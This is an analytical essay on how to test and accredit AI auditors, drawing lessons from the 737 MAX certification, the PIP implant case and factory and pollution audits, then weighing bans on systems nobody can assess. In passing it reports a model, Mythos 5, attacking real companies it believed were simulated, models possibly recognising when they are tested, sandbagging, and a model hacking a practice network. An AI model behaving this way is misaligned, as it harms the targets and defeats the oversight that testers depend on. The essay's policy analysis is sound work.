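Even a small test can help show whether an auditor is competent. Suppose that, to pass, an auditor must find the fault in at least eight of ten faulty systems. If the cases are independent and the auditor has the same chance of catching each fault, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing.

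| Auditor's true catch rate | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 faults |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 35% | 0.5% |

The bottom row is close to the success rate of the AI agent in *AuditBench* that could only converse with the models, and an auditor at that level would almost never pass. An auditor who finds 60% of faults would pass about one time in six, or 42% of the time if the accreditor allowed three attempts. A ten-case test can therefore exclude the worst auditors but can't show that those who pass are excellent. Even for an auditor who found all ten faults, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate would be 26%.

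Adding ten sound AI systems and allowing at most two false alarms would bring the test to 20 audits. That is affordable for a system that ranks CVs, if each audit takes a few days. For frontier AI, 20 audits at even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would cost $6 million to $12 million for each audit firm tested, so accreditors would have to test smaller parts of an audit. They could ask a specialist team to examine one doctored model for a week, or hide a record of an overruled safety objection in the files a governance auditor has to sample.

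The results should also show which kinds of fault an auditor finds, since the *AuditBench* agent was far better at finding some habits than others. A client who saw only an average could hire an auditor who is weak at finding the fault the client is worried about. Reporting results by kind of fault would fit the specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues suggest.

Unlike an exam, a blind test reflects an auditor's independence as well as competence, because the auditor believes that a paying client wants good news. An auditor who knows about a test will try to find the fault. If a firm does well in open tests and badly in blind ones, the accreditor has good reason to suspect that it finds faults and plays them down.

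Keeping the tests blind would be difficult for frontier models. Only a handful of companies make these models, and auditors know those companies well, so a real company would have to submit a model with a planted fault during a real audit. The company might warn the auditor about the test if it wanted to keep working with them. The accreditor would have to choose the fault, tell as few people at the company as possible, and reveal the test before the auditor published anything about the real product. Hiring software has more providers, so an accreditor could more easily invent a convincing fictional one.

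Accreditors can only plant faults they have thought of. Before July 2026, hardly anyone would have built a test around a model that attacks real companies because it has persuaded itself that they are simulated. An auditor could have passed every blind test available that spring and still cleared Mythos 5.

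## What does the record of other industries show?

Aircraft certification has much of what AI auditing lacks, including detailed rules, experienced examiners and a long record of accidents to learn from. It has worked well, with only one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. Yet in March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 with a flight-control function that Boeing had put in too low a hazard class. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

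### The wrong hazard class for MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the tail stabilizer to push the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

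Aircraft makers sort possible failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The class determines how strong the safeguards must be. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it was unlikely and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, explains that in making this choice, Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately.

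Boeing had pilots test the assumption in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the flights that crashed, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the crews had to make sense of all this at once. On the first, a Lion Air flight, the stabilizer automatically pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The assumption had some basis, because a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. But a hazard classification must also account for crews who don't diagnose the fault in time.

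After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumed response time to the FAA's guidance for test flights, which often allowed one second to notice a malfunction and three to react. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer by little more than one degree, which seemed easy to overcome, but the first automatic movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds. The panel found no studies supporting the assumed times, and it cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

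Boeing also changed MCAS after analysing it. The system was originally meant for high speeds, but Boeing extended it to low speeds in March 2016. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the old hazard class. The written safety assessment was never updated past an earlier set of software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one before the next.

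One of the panel's objections was to a probability used in the safety assessment of MCAS. The limit for a failure classed as "hazardous" was one in ten million. The assessment met it partly by factoring in a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this kind of calculation. A reviewer would have needed considerable expertise to notice the problem.

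### Why the regulator did not catch it

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office covered five families of Boeing aircraft, with two technical staff assigned to each. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing and added more later. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them too.

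Regulators around the world use delegation to draw on manufacturers' expertise, and the review panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with adequate oversight. But a regulator has to know enough about a system to decide which parts to examine itself. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents, and different FAA groups heard about different aspects of it. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The FAA received the hazard analysis too late to influence the design.

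The panel believes that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel's experts already knew about the crashes when they made this judgement, but it is plausible because MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the rules had not anticipated.

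Lack of skill, access and independence all contributed, and nobody has measured how much each mattered. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, and its engineers had only fragments of the relevant information. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

Checking whether everyone followed procedure would not have helped. The US Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure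 argue that two crashes of a compliant aircraft prove the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". Two crashes of one model cannot establish how often the FAA clears dangerous designs, but they do show that an experienced examiner can follow its procedures and still accept the wrong classification.

The case also affects estimates of how many public auditors AI would need. Stein and colleagues used the staffing of civil aviation regulators as one of their benchmarks, but the review panel doubted that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had enough engineers. An AI regulator that adopted aviation's ratio of staff to revenue might therefore be understaffed too.

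When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the FAA concentrates on the parts that have changed and those affected by the change. This rule helped hide the MCAS problem. The angle sensors were the same as on the older 737, so they got little attention, although their failure had become much more dangerous once MCAS depended on them. Similarly, when a company connects an unchanged language model to its payment system, an auditor who examines only the new connection may never ask what happens when the model makes one of its usual mistakes.

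### What the breast-implant certifier did not have to inspect

Understanding MCAS took expertise in software, aerodynamics and pilots' behaviour. The fault in the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was much simpler. French authorities established in 2010 that the company had filled them with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

PIP had appointed the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV audited PIP's quality system, the procedures that were supposed to control its production. Such an audit can confirm that a manufacturer has a rule about buying approved silicone without establishing what is inside the implants.

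Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was using the wrong silicone if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) mostly favoured certifiers. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could remain in force.

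The second part of the ruling gives patients less protection than it appears to. An auditor who never examines the product or the invoices is unlikely to find evidence of a problem, so the duty to investigate may arise only after a surgeon complains or an authority intervenes. PIP could also have prepared for visits it knew about.

The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. But Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court left national courts to decide whether a patient can hold a notified body directly liable. A notified body therefore could not tell from the ruling alone what it might have to pay for a careless audit.

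More training would have helped little, because the auditor's job did not include inspecting the silicone. An auditor needs no medical knowledge to compare the amount of approved silicone a company bought with the number of implants it sold. That comparison might not have exposed PIP, since a dishonest company may also falsify its records, but a laboratory could have tested implants from a hospital's stock. The remedy was to widen what auditors had to inspect, and the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits.

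AI auditors could do something similar cheaply. Suppose a company documents one face-recognition model for its notified body and sells customers another. The notified body could buy the product under a different name, run the same photographs through both versions and compare the results. Like the laboratory test, this would only show whether the company had sold the version it documented, not whether that version was safe.

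### What training and experience do for factory auditors

The failures at Boeing and PIP are single cases, chosen because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how much auditors would improve with more training. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Most of the audits checked whether suppliers to international brands met the brands' rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits.

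The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The researchers estimated how this number varied with the auditors by comparing audits of the same factory, so that permanent differences between factories would not distort the results.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more training course for the team's most-trained member | 0.14 more (2%) |
| A graduate degree on the team | No clear difference |
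| Somebody on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more (about 5%) |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but possibly by chance |

Experience helped too, though each additional year helped less. The study's rounded coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had been at the company for five years would report about 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had been there for one. The benefit peaks at roughly nine years. Experienced auditors learn tricks such as detecting child labour when the children are absent on the day of the visit, but they may also become more willing to overlook minor violations.

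The training courses taught specific skills, such as interpreting labour laws and spotting manipulated payrolls. These courses made a difference while graduate degrees apparently did not, which is a reason to be wary of accrediting AI auditors on the strength of their degrees. The effect was modest, however, as a team needed about seven extra courses to report one more violation. Having the supplier pay for the audit cancelled out the benefit of roughly four courses.

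The auditing company assigned teams mostly by language and availability rather than at random, which makes it less likely that the best auditors went to the worst factories. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and according to the researchers' interviews, they did not base that decision on how many violations a factory had.

A higher count also does not necessarily mean a more accurate audit, because nobody knew how many violations each factory really had. An auditor is unlikely to invent a blocked fire exit, so most of the additional violations were probably real. But the figures leave out any violations that every team missed. Short and colleagues recall a 2012 fire that killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a standard prohibiting both.

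The study also could not show why auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They may have searched less thoroughly, or they may have found the same violations and left some out. Better training would help with the first problem, but probably not the second.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat dealt with the second problem directly. Industrial plants there had to commission environmental audits, and normally they chose and paid the auditors themselves. For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, this created an obvious conflict of interest. Over two years they compared plants that kept the normal system with plants under a reformed one, which had four elements:

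- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for that pattern, because bad equipment or little training would produce errors on both sides of the limit rather than readings clustered just below it.

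The reform made auditors' reports more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. Plants under the reformed system then reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report. The drop in emissions is important because more honest audits would not necessarily have reduced pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so their main comparison cannot show how much each element contributed. A government that adopted only the central fee, without rechecks, might see much less benefit. The experiment still provides the best evidence on auditors' honesty among the four cases, because the researchers assigned auditors at random and compared their reports with independent measurements.

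### Remedies for skill and remedies for honesty

A lack of skill and a lack of honesty need different remedies, and using the wrong one wastes money. Training in how to measure smoke would not have stopped Gujarat's auditors from reporting false readings. The FAA's engineers did not know how MCAS worked, and they would have understood it no better if their pay had come from a different fund.

| Remedy | What it mainly improves | Evidence |
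|---|---|---|
| Training in specific audit skills | Skill | Factory audits |
| Experience, up to a point | Skill | Factory audits |
| More specialists at the regulator, who see the design early | Skill and access | Experts' judgement after the 737 MAX crashes |
| Duty to examine the product and business records | Access | Reasoning from the PIP case |
| Rotating auditors | Honesty, and possibly a fresh eye | Factory audits |
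| Assignment and payment by someone other than the audited company | Honesty | Gujarat; factory audits on payment |
| Random rechecks and a bonus for accuracy | Honesty | Gujarat, as part of the package |

Some measures meant to keep auditors honest could make AI auditors less competent. In Gujarat, auditors could be assigned at random because they all measured pollution. If a regulator drew from a list of all AI auditors, it might send an expert on hiring software to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. It would have to draw within each specialism, and for frontier models some specialisms may have only two or three firms. Rotation also reduces competence at first, because a new team needs time to understand a complicated system. The 4% effect in factories may be too small to justify rotating AI auditors.

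Rechecks are easier to carry over to AI. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest auditors may get different readings. But an AI developer can keep an exact copy of the audited version, its settings and the test questions, so a second team can repeat the tests months later. The law would have to require developers to keep these copies and let the second team use them.

The more often rechecks expose false reports, the better they deter them. Suppose an auditor gains *G* by falsely passing a system and loses *L* if caught. If a regulator rechecks a share *q* of audits, and a recheck exposes a false pass with probability *d*, the auditor can expect to lose by cheating when *qdL* is greater than *G*. With one audit in ten rechecked and certain detection, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain. If rechecks expose only half of the false passes, it must exceed 20 times the gain.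 Detection is nearly certain when an audit tests whether a CV ranker shortlists fewer people with career gaps and the recheck uses the same applications. It is much less certain for a frontier model's hidden tendencies, and a harsh penalty would also punish auditors who had honestly missed them.

For frontier models, a regulator could start with a narrower recheck of whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and described the results correctly. That would deter fabrication without punishing auditors for missing a fault that the second team might have missed too.

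Remedies for a lack of skill depend more on knowing what can go wrong. Factory auditors work from a checklist of yes-or-no questions about hazards such as locked exits and missing first-aid supplies, and the dangers these pose change little from year to year. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to organic food and found that nearly all had specific standards for what the auditor should examine. Trainers can build courses around such standards.

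AI has some known faults of this kind, but its auditors have also overlooked large ones. Raji and colleagues describe how the US standards institute, NIST, regularly tested face-recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. NIST had the staff, software and photographs to check this, but it did not ask the question. After outside researchers published an audit on the subject, called Gender Shades, NIST measured the differences and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

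Once somebody has asked such a question, it can go on a checklist and into training courses, and accreditors can plant the fault in test systems. Auditing hiring and face-recognition software could therefore resemble factory inspection within a few years, provided the products don't change too much. Frontier models change within months, and each new ability can create faults that no checklist covers. Auditing them is more like certifying the 737 MAX, whose examiners knew aircraft well but misjudged the part that was new.

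## Should a system be prohibited when its auditor cannot assess it?

The FAA's engineers did not know that they had misjudged MCAS. An AI auditor may at least realise that they cannot tell whether a system is dangerous. Under California's AB 1405 they will have to disclose that gap, but the provider can go on selling the system. A stricter rule would keep it off the market until somebody can judge it. The argument for such a rule is short:

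1. Some AI systems can do grave harm.
2. Permission to sell or use such a system should rest on a justified judgement that its risk is acceptable.
3. An auditor who lacks the skill or methods to assess the system cannot supply that judgement.
4. The law should therefore withhold permission.

The argument for prohibiting a system that its auditor cannot assess needs two more premises: that nobody else can assess the system, and that this particular system could do grave harm. Another auditor may be able to assess it. And although some AI systems can do grave harm, this one may be a program that only plans lunch menus.

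A developer might also point out that most software goes on sale without anyone's permission, and that people take many small risks without studying them. That is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct. But when one mistake could kill thousands, permission needs a justified judgement. Even someone who favours taking the chance should estimate how likely the harm is, and an auditor who cannot tell whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion has not provided that estimate.

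### Who is unable to assess it?

Suppose the provider of the CV ranker hires a firm of privacy lawyers who have never tested a hiring tool. They cannot tell whether it discriminates, but a team with a statistician and a recruitment specialist could find out in a few weeks. If the law banned the ranker because the lawyers could not tell, its legality would depend on which auditor the provider hired. The argument supports only a duty to find a better auditor and to wait for the result before selling the ranker.

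Even that duty needs a safeguard, because a provider whose careful auditor answers "we cannot tell" could switch to a careless one who would pass the system. The law could require the provider to show every earlier report to the next auditor, and require that auditor to explain what they can do that the previous one could not.

Sometimes the only people who can assess a system are not accredited. A government could assign its own testers or appoint a panel of academics for that case. If it does neither, a ban penalizes the provider for the state's failure to accredit the right people. A short delay seems fair, with a deadline by which the authority must name an examiner.

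The argument for prohibition is much stronger when nobody can assess the system. For example, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models are safer than Mythos 5 or just better at recognising when they are being tested. Hiring another audit firm would not settle that disagreement, because the firm would have no better method.

Taken literally, this version would prohibit almost every leading model on sale, since nobody can show how any of them will behave in every situation users create. It is more reasonable when applied to a specific harm. Testers may not know whether a model would attack a hospital's network if given the chance, but this hardly matters if the model is too weak to break in. An unpredictable model can therefore be permitted if it is too weak to cause the harm, provided testers can rule out sandbagging.

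OpenAI cannot argue that GPT-6 Astra is too poor at hacking to be dangerous, since the model broke into AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run. OpenAI would instead need evidence that safeguards and the model's own tendencies will keep this ability from doing harm. Testers' methods are weakest at assessing those safeguards and tendencies.

### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof decides cases that the evidence cannot settle, including those in which an auditor cannot assess a system. Several published proposals would put that burden on developers, although they are based on the danger of the systems rather than on auditors' lack of skill.

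*From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposes "unlawfulness by default". A developer would first assess its system's risk and self-certify the result. If the risk is high, the developer would have to apply to a strict regulator, such as a data protection agency, and prove that the system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its legal basis and purpose are legitimate.

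Their later article, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023), turns this into a licence. It takes its definition of high risk from the draft AI Act and would apply the requirements first to the largest companies' most troubling practices. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that Europe's standards bodies are not yet equipped to judge the civil rights questions involved, but would rely on them until more suitable bodies exist. Their rule would keep a system off the market when its examiner admits to not understanding it, but an examiner who wrongly thinks they understand the system could still license it.

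*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first posted in October 2023, comes closest to proposing a ban on systems that nobody can assess. Miotti, who is affiliated with the campaign group Control AI and the company Conjecture, is concerned with human extinction. He would prohibit anyone except an international consortium from developing a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Developers of models between that cap and a lower "danger threshold" would have to give regulators affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, which might include a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative.

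Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. His rule would therefore work as a ban between the two thresholds until someone found out how. His upper limit is also strict, at one-hundredth of the computing power at which Illinois requires only an annual audit.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They therefore hold that the duty applies even though most experts who warn of extinction do not claim that it is likely.

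A duty to regulate is weaker than a duty to prohibit. Precaution is a reason to regulate a system even if nobody has proved it dangerous, but it does not settle whether a government should require better tests, restrict sales or ban the system. It also gives little support for banning a discriminatory CV ranker, because such a system does not threaten anyone's survival.

American proposals range from outright prohibition to a burden on the government. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. A good audit would presumably not exempt a system with the listed traits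 from the ban, but a competent examiner would still have to decide whether a system has them.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). If no auditor can tell whether a model is dangerous, the government can hardly prove that a catastrophe is imminent, so the model stays on sale. This default protects developers from arbitrary bans, and it also benefits Anthropic, which sells such models.

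| Position | Systems covered | Result if nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Malgieri and Pasquale | High-risk uses, starting with the largest companies | Unlawful, because the developer has not proved its case |
| Miotti | Models between the danger threshold and the cap | Prohibited |
| Druzin and colleagues | AI that might cause human extinction | States must act, but not necessarily by a ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed traits | Depends on who decides whether a system has the traits |
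| Anthropic's draft bill | Models that the government wants to block | Lawful, because the government has not proved its case |

Current federal policy is closer to Anthropic's draft. The Hoover Institution reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, and that under its explicit terms the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

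### Finding the dangerous systems before anyone has assessed them

A rule that prohibits dangerous systems until someone has assessed them is circular, because the assessment is supposed to show which systems are dangerous. The "unlawfulness by default" proposal relies on the developer's own risk assessment as the first step, so a developer that overlooks a danger, or prefers not to see it, would never reach the regulator. To avoid this, the law has to use a proxy for danger that someone else can check beforehand, such as the system's use, the computing power behind it or its novelty.

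The EU's list of high-risk uses covers the CV ranker before anybody tests it, but omits a programming assistant that can also break into networks. The number of people a system affects is no better a guide to danger. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with systems that affect more than a million people, but also point out that a small start-up might sell a very risky program for scoring students.

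Before a model exists, a regulator can ask how much computing power its training will use. Companies that rent out computing power may also notice a very large training run that a developer has not reported. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that better algorithms can give smaller models abilities first seen in larger ones. Further training, clever prompting or extra software tools can also push a model over a capability threshold after a regulator has approved the model.

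A fixed number also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed a slower one that fell under the limit. Miotti accepts that regulators would have to keep revising his thresholds as methods improve.

Novelty deserves attention because examiners often misjudge what they have not seen before, but it can be hard to recognize. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, and it is just as hard to say when a modified AI system becomes a new one. A little extra training, or software that lets a model carry out longer tasks, may change its risks considerably, while a newly trained model with the same design and data as its predecessor may behave much like it.

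A regulator could combine these proxies. An inaccurate proxy does limited damage if it only selects systems for examination and competent examiners can clear a harmless one, such as the lunch planner, in an afternoon. But if nobody can assess a harmless system that the proxy has selected, a ban could last for years. A crude proxy is therefore good enough to justify requiring an audit, but not a long ban.

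A long ban should require some positive sign of danger, such as a successful attack on a practice network, in addition to the auditor's inability to assess the system. Testers can find such signs more easily than they can prove safety. Large computing power or obvious novelty could justify a short pause while testers look for these signs. This approach would let through a dangerous model that hid its abilities well, but it would avoid banning many harmless ones.

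### Why an AI model is harder to approve than a medicine

The approval of medicines is the usual model for banning a product until its developer shows that it should be allowed. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a regime where a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

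The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would need to convince itself, so the veto makes firms test more. A drug company also needs approval for its future products, which gives it a reason to behave well even when its current ones are profitable.

Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that make this work for medicines, several of which frontier AI meets poorly.

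| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that other companies can retrain or build into new software |
| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor applies for approval | A few well-known developers, but many companies that adapt and deploy their models |
| Known harms with measurable rates | Liver damage, for example, measured in large trials | Some harms that nobody has imagined, and others without agreed probabilities |
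| Visible testing | Registered trials involving outside scientists | Inconsistent records, and internal tests that companies may not document |
| Visible development | Insurers and prescribers make secret sales difficult | Very large training runs may be detectable, but smaller ones may not be |

They consider two obstacles the most serious. One is enforcing the tests and the restrictions on development and release. The other is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined harms. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators stress-tested financial institutions but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

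The lack of indicators weakens the case for a ban presented as an approval process, because a regulator that cannot measure the risk has no good basis for approving a system. It can accept weak evidence or refuse every application, which is in effect a moratorium. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to release may welcome a moratorium, but they should defend it openly instead of promising developers a fair hearing.

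Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. American drug regulators had no veto over most medicines until the 1930s, and the science of testing developed alongside their powers. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that it is dangerous for regulators to learn gradually if the worst harms occur in the meantime. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval for frontier AI, but sets out steps for governments to take first.

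Since 2024, testers have become much better at measuring some abilities, particularly hacking. They have made less progress in predicting whether a model with those abilities will misuse them. An approval regime could therefore begin with the abilities that examiners can measure, but it would still have no reliable test for the rest.

Guha and colleagues doubt that American institutions could run such a regime. They found no federal agency well placed or resourced to audit AI, and note that relying on outside auditors means trusting them to be independent and accurate. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that setting up a licensing agency, with the staff and standards it would need, would take months, if not years.

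Narrow systems are easier to assess than general-purpose ones. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first of them in 1995. A reviewer of software that reads X-rays knows what the product is for and can test it on X-rays. Guha and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single task to test, and that frequent updates make it unclear when a developer must apply for approval again. Even the FDA has had to experiment with plans that approve limited future changes in advance.

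Guha and colleagues also ask whether restricting AI would reduce the harm the restriction targets. In one 2023 exercise, students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explain how to obtain them. Guha and colleagues reply that Wikipedia contains substantially similar pointers, so controls on laboratories and their suppliers might do more good. This argument was fair for the chatbots of 2023 but would be a poor one for GPT-6 Astra's hacking, because Wikipedia is no substitute for a system that can break into a hardened network.

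### Lost benefits and protected incumbents

Banning a system also withholds its benefits. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists several that a pre-approval requirement would delay, including faster drug discovery, help with reading medical scans and the detection of security flaws. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a medicine, because the delay might slow progress across the economy.

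The objection is weaker against a ban that covers only systems nobody can assess. Such a ban would not cover software that reads scans, for example, because it has a defined purpose and hospitals can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Customers could also keep using older models that auditors understand. But a new model may be valuable because it can do what older ones cannot. If it can find security flaws, for instance, it could help both attackers and defenders. A government would then have to weigh the benefit lost to a ban against the possible harm.

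The harm a ban causes also depends on its timing. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, after people had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale report that many users suffered emotional distress, and argue that checks before release avoid having to choose between leaving a harmful product in use and harming users by withdrawing it. The same reasoning counts against suddenly banning models already in wide use. They allow for treating older applications as already licensed, which would spare users a sudden withdrawal but might leave a dangerous system on the market.

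Established companies can bear delays and legal costs more easily than start-ups. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that the median new medicine costs $1.141 billion to bring to market, and warn that AI licensing could concentrate development in a few large firms. Exempting small companies would only partly solve this problem, because a small company can also sell a dangerous system. Public testers could examine its product at low cost, and larger applicants' fees could help fund the testers, as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA.

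Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them all. A ban that concentrated the market would therefore be easier to enforce, but critics would have more reason to dislike it. The cost of training already keeps most companies out of the market for the most advanced models, so a ban would concentrate that market less than the market for hiring software.

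### The incentive to keep auditors weak

If a system is illegal until auditors can assess it, anyone who wants to block it has a reason to keep auditors incompetent. A legislature hostile to AI could refuse to fund testing, and a company with an approved model could lobby against the methods auditors would need to approve a rival's model.

Allowing unassessed systems to be sold by default creates the same temptation for developers, who gain by giving auditors little access and funding no research into better tests. Developers control the access and have most of the money, so their temptation probably matters more. Under a ban, they would have a strong reason to open their records and help auditors improve, but also a reason to press for easier tests.

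The law would have to say in advance what evidence would end the ban, to keep opponents from abusing it. European medical device rules show what can happen when the law doesn't say what is enough. They required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and in 2012 a revised standard ruled out economic considerations. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the notified bodies' industry group was then unsure where manufacturers should stop. Some consultants told clients to record their cost calculations in a separate document.

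If the standard for lifting a ban were vague, an AI developer could reduce the risk again and again without earning permission to sell. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that something similar has already happened in the United States. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks over safety concerns, and OpenAI delayed the rollout of ChatGPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. According to Cato, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The institute opposes such vetting in general, but secret standards should also worry people who favour it.

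### Development abroad

A developer that cannot get permission in one country may move to another. Carpenter and Ezell expect looser rules to attract laboratories and data centres. They think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines because AI's risks spread more easily.

The history of medicines gives some reason to think that looser rules in one place need not weaken stricter rules elsewhere. Europe long demanded less evidence than the United States but moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to satisfy that market's regulator, wherever its laboratory is.

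How much a national ban helps depends on the harm. A French ban on an unassessed hiring tool would protect French applicants even if companies elsewhere kept using it. But if France banned an unassessed model that can break into networks, someone abroad could still use the model to attack a French hospital. Miotti proposes a treaty, which would begin with one major country limiting its own developers and inviting others to join. Until several countries agree, a national ban on a frontier model reduces the danger from that country's own companies and users, but not from those abroad.

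A national ban on systems that auditors cannot assess has some value when most of the leading developers work under the government that imposes it. A country with no frontier developers gains little from such a ban, except protection against accidents and misuse at home.

### Auditors who wrongly think they can tell

A ban that applies only when an auditor admits it cannot assess a system will miss cases where the auditor is confident but wrong. The university group that tested the CV ranker with male and female names would have passed it without suspecting that it penalised career gaps. Even auditors who have doubts may keep quiet, because their firm could lose the client.

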